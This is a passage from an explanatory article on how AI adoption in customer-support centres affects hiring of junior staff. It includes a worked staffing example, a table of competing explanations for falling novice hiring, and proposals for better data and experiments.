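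Operators plan to cut costs. TP, formerly Teleperformance, the group behind the AI interviews in the Philippines, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. These are goals and forecasts, and both companies want investors to believe them.

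In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, call-centre workers who change jobs rarely move up. About one in nine moves into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Why novices can gain in trials and lose in hiring

Novices improved most in nearly every early trial, yet employers now hire fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile these findings with a version of the task model. They argue that a trial holds the division of work fixed, while an employer can change it.

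A hypothetical support centre has 60 junior staff, ten on each of six kinds of problem, and 40 senior staff who handle four harder kinds. The number of customers stays the same. AI takes over one of the junior kinds completely, which removes ten junior jobs. On the other five it makes juniors 25 per cent faster, so 40 people can do the work of 50. The centre now needs 40 juniors instead of 60, and still needs 40 seniors. A trial on the five remaining kinds would correctly report a 25 per cent gain for juniors, even though the centre needs a third fewer of them.

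Some of the jobs could come back if juniors with AI took on work that seniors used to do. If ten juniors could handle one of the harder kinds of problem, the centre would need 50 juniors and 30 seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for this shift in job advertisements and found little sign of it. But tasks that AI can do were disappearing from junior advertisements faster at adopting firms than at other firms, which was not the case for senior advertisements. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percentage points, though the estimate is only marginally statistically significant.

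The example assumes a fixed number of customers, but in Bessen's formula cheaper support could bring in enough new business to restore the lost jobs. This effect has not yet appeared in junior employment at the adopting firms.

The payroll study's distinction between two kinds of knowledge suggests another reason. Employers pay recruits largely for knowledge from courses and manuals, and AI now supplies much of it. The AI assistant in Brynjolfsson and Li's support-centre study made recruits better at their jobs, but such a tool helps only people the company has already hired.

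Firms have also traditionally recovered the cost of training juniors through the routine work juniors do. If AI does that work, training them costs the firm more than it gets back, and each firm can hope to recruit people trained elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that the economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior staff would come from if junior roles disappeared.

The competing explanations predict different things in the records.

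| Why employers might hire fewer novices | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| AI does the tasks novices used to do | Output holds up with fewer novices, and those tasks vanish from job advertisements |
| Employers expect AI to do them soon | Hiring falls before the tools are in use and recovers where they disappoint |
| High interest rates or earlier over-hiring | Hiring falls at similar firms that don't use AI and recovers as conditions ease |
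| Offshoring | The same company's staff abroad grow as hiring at home falls |
| Training no longer pays | Firms hire people with a few years' experience instead, and their pay rises |

No American data set tracks a company's AI use, its staff at home and abroad, and their output. ADP's payroll records don't show AI use, and neither they nor Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample covers a company's staff abroad or measures how much work the remaining staff finish. Companies that sell AI tools know which firms bought them and when, so linking their sales records to payrolls would remove much of the guesswork about adoption.

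A company with many similar sites, such as a large call centre operator, could run an experiment in which it gives an AI agent to a random half of them and, for two years, lets local managers decide whom to hire. Unlike the trials so far, this would measure staffing as well as output. Extending the Danish study past December 2024 would be quicker, because its survey is already linked to the registers, and would cover the years in which employers began to use agents.
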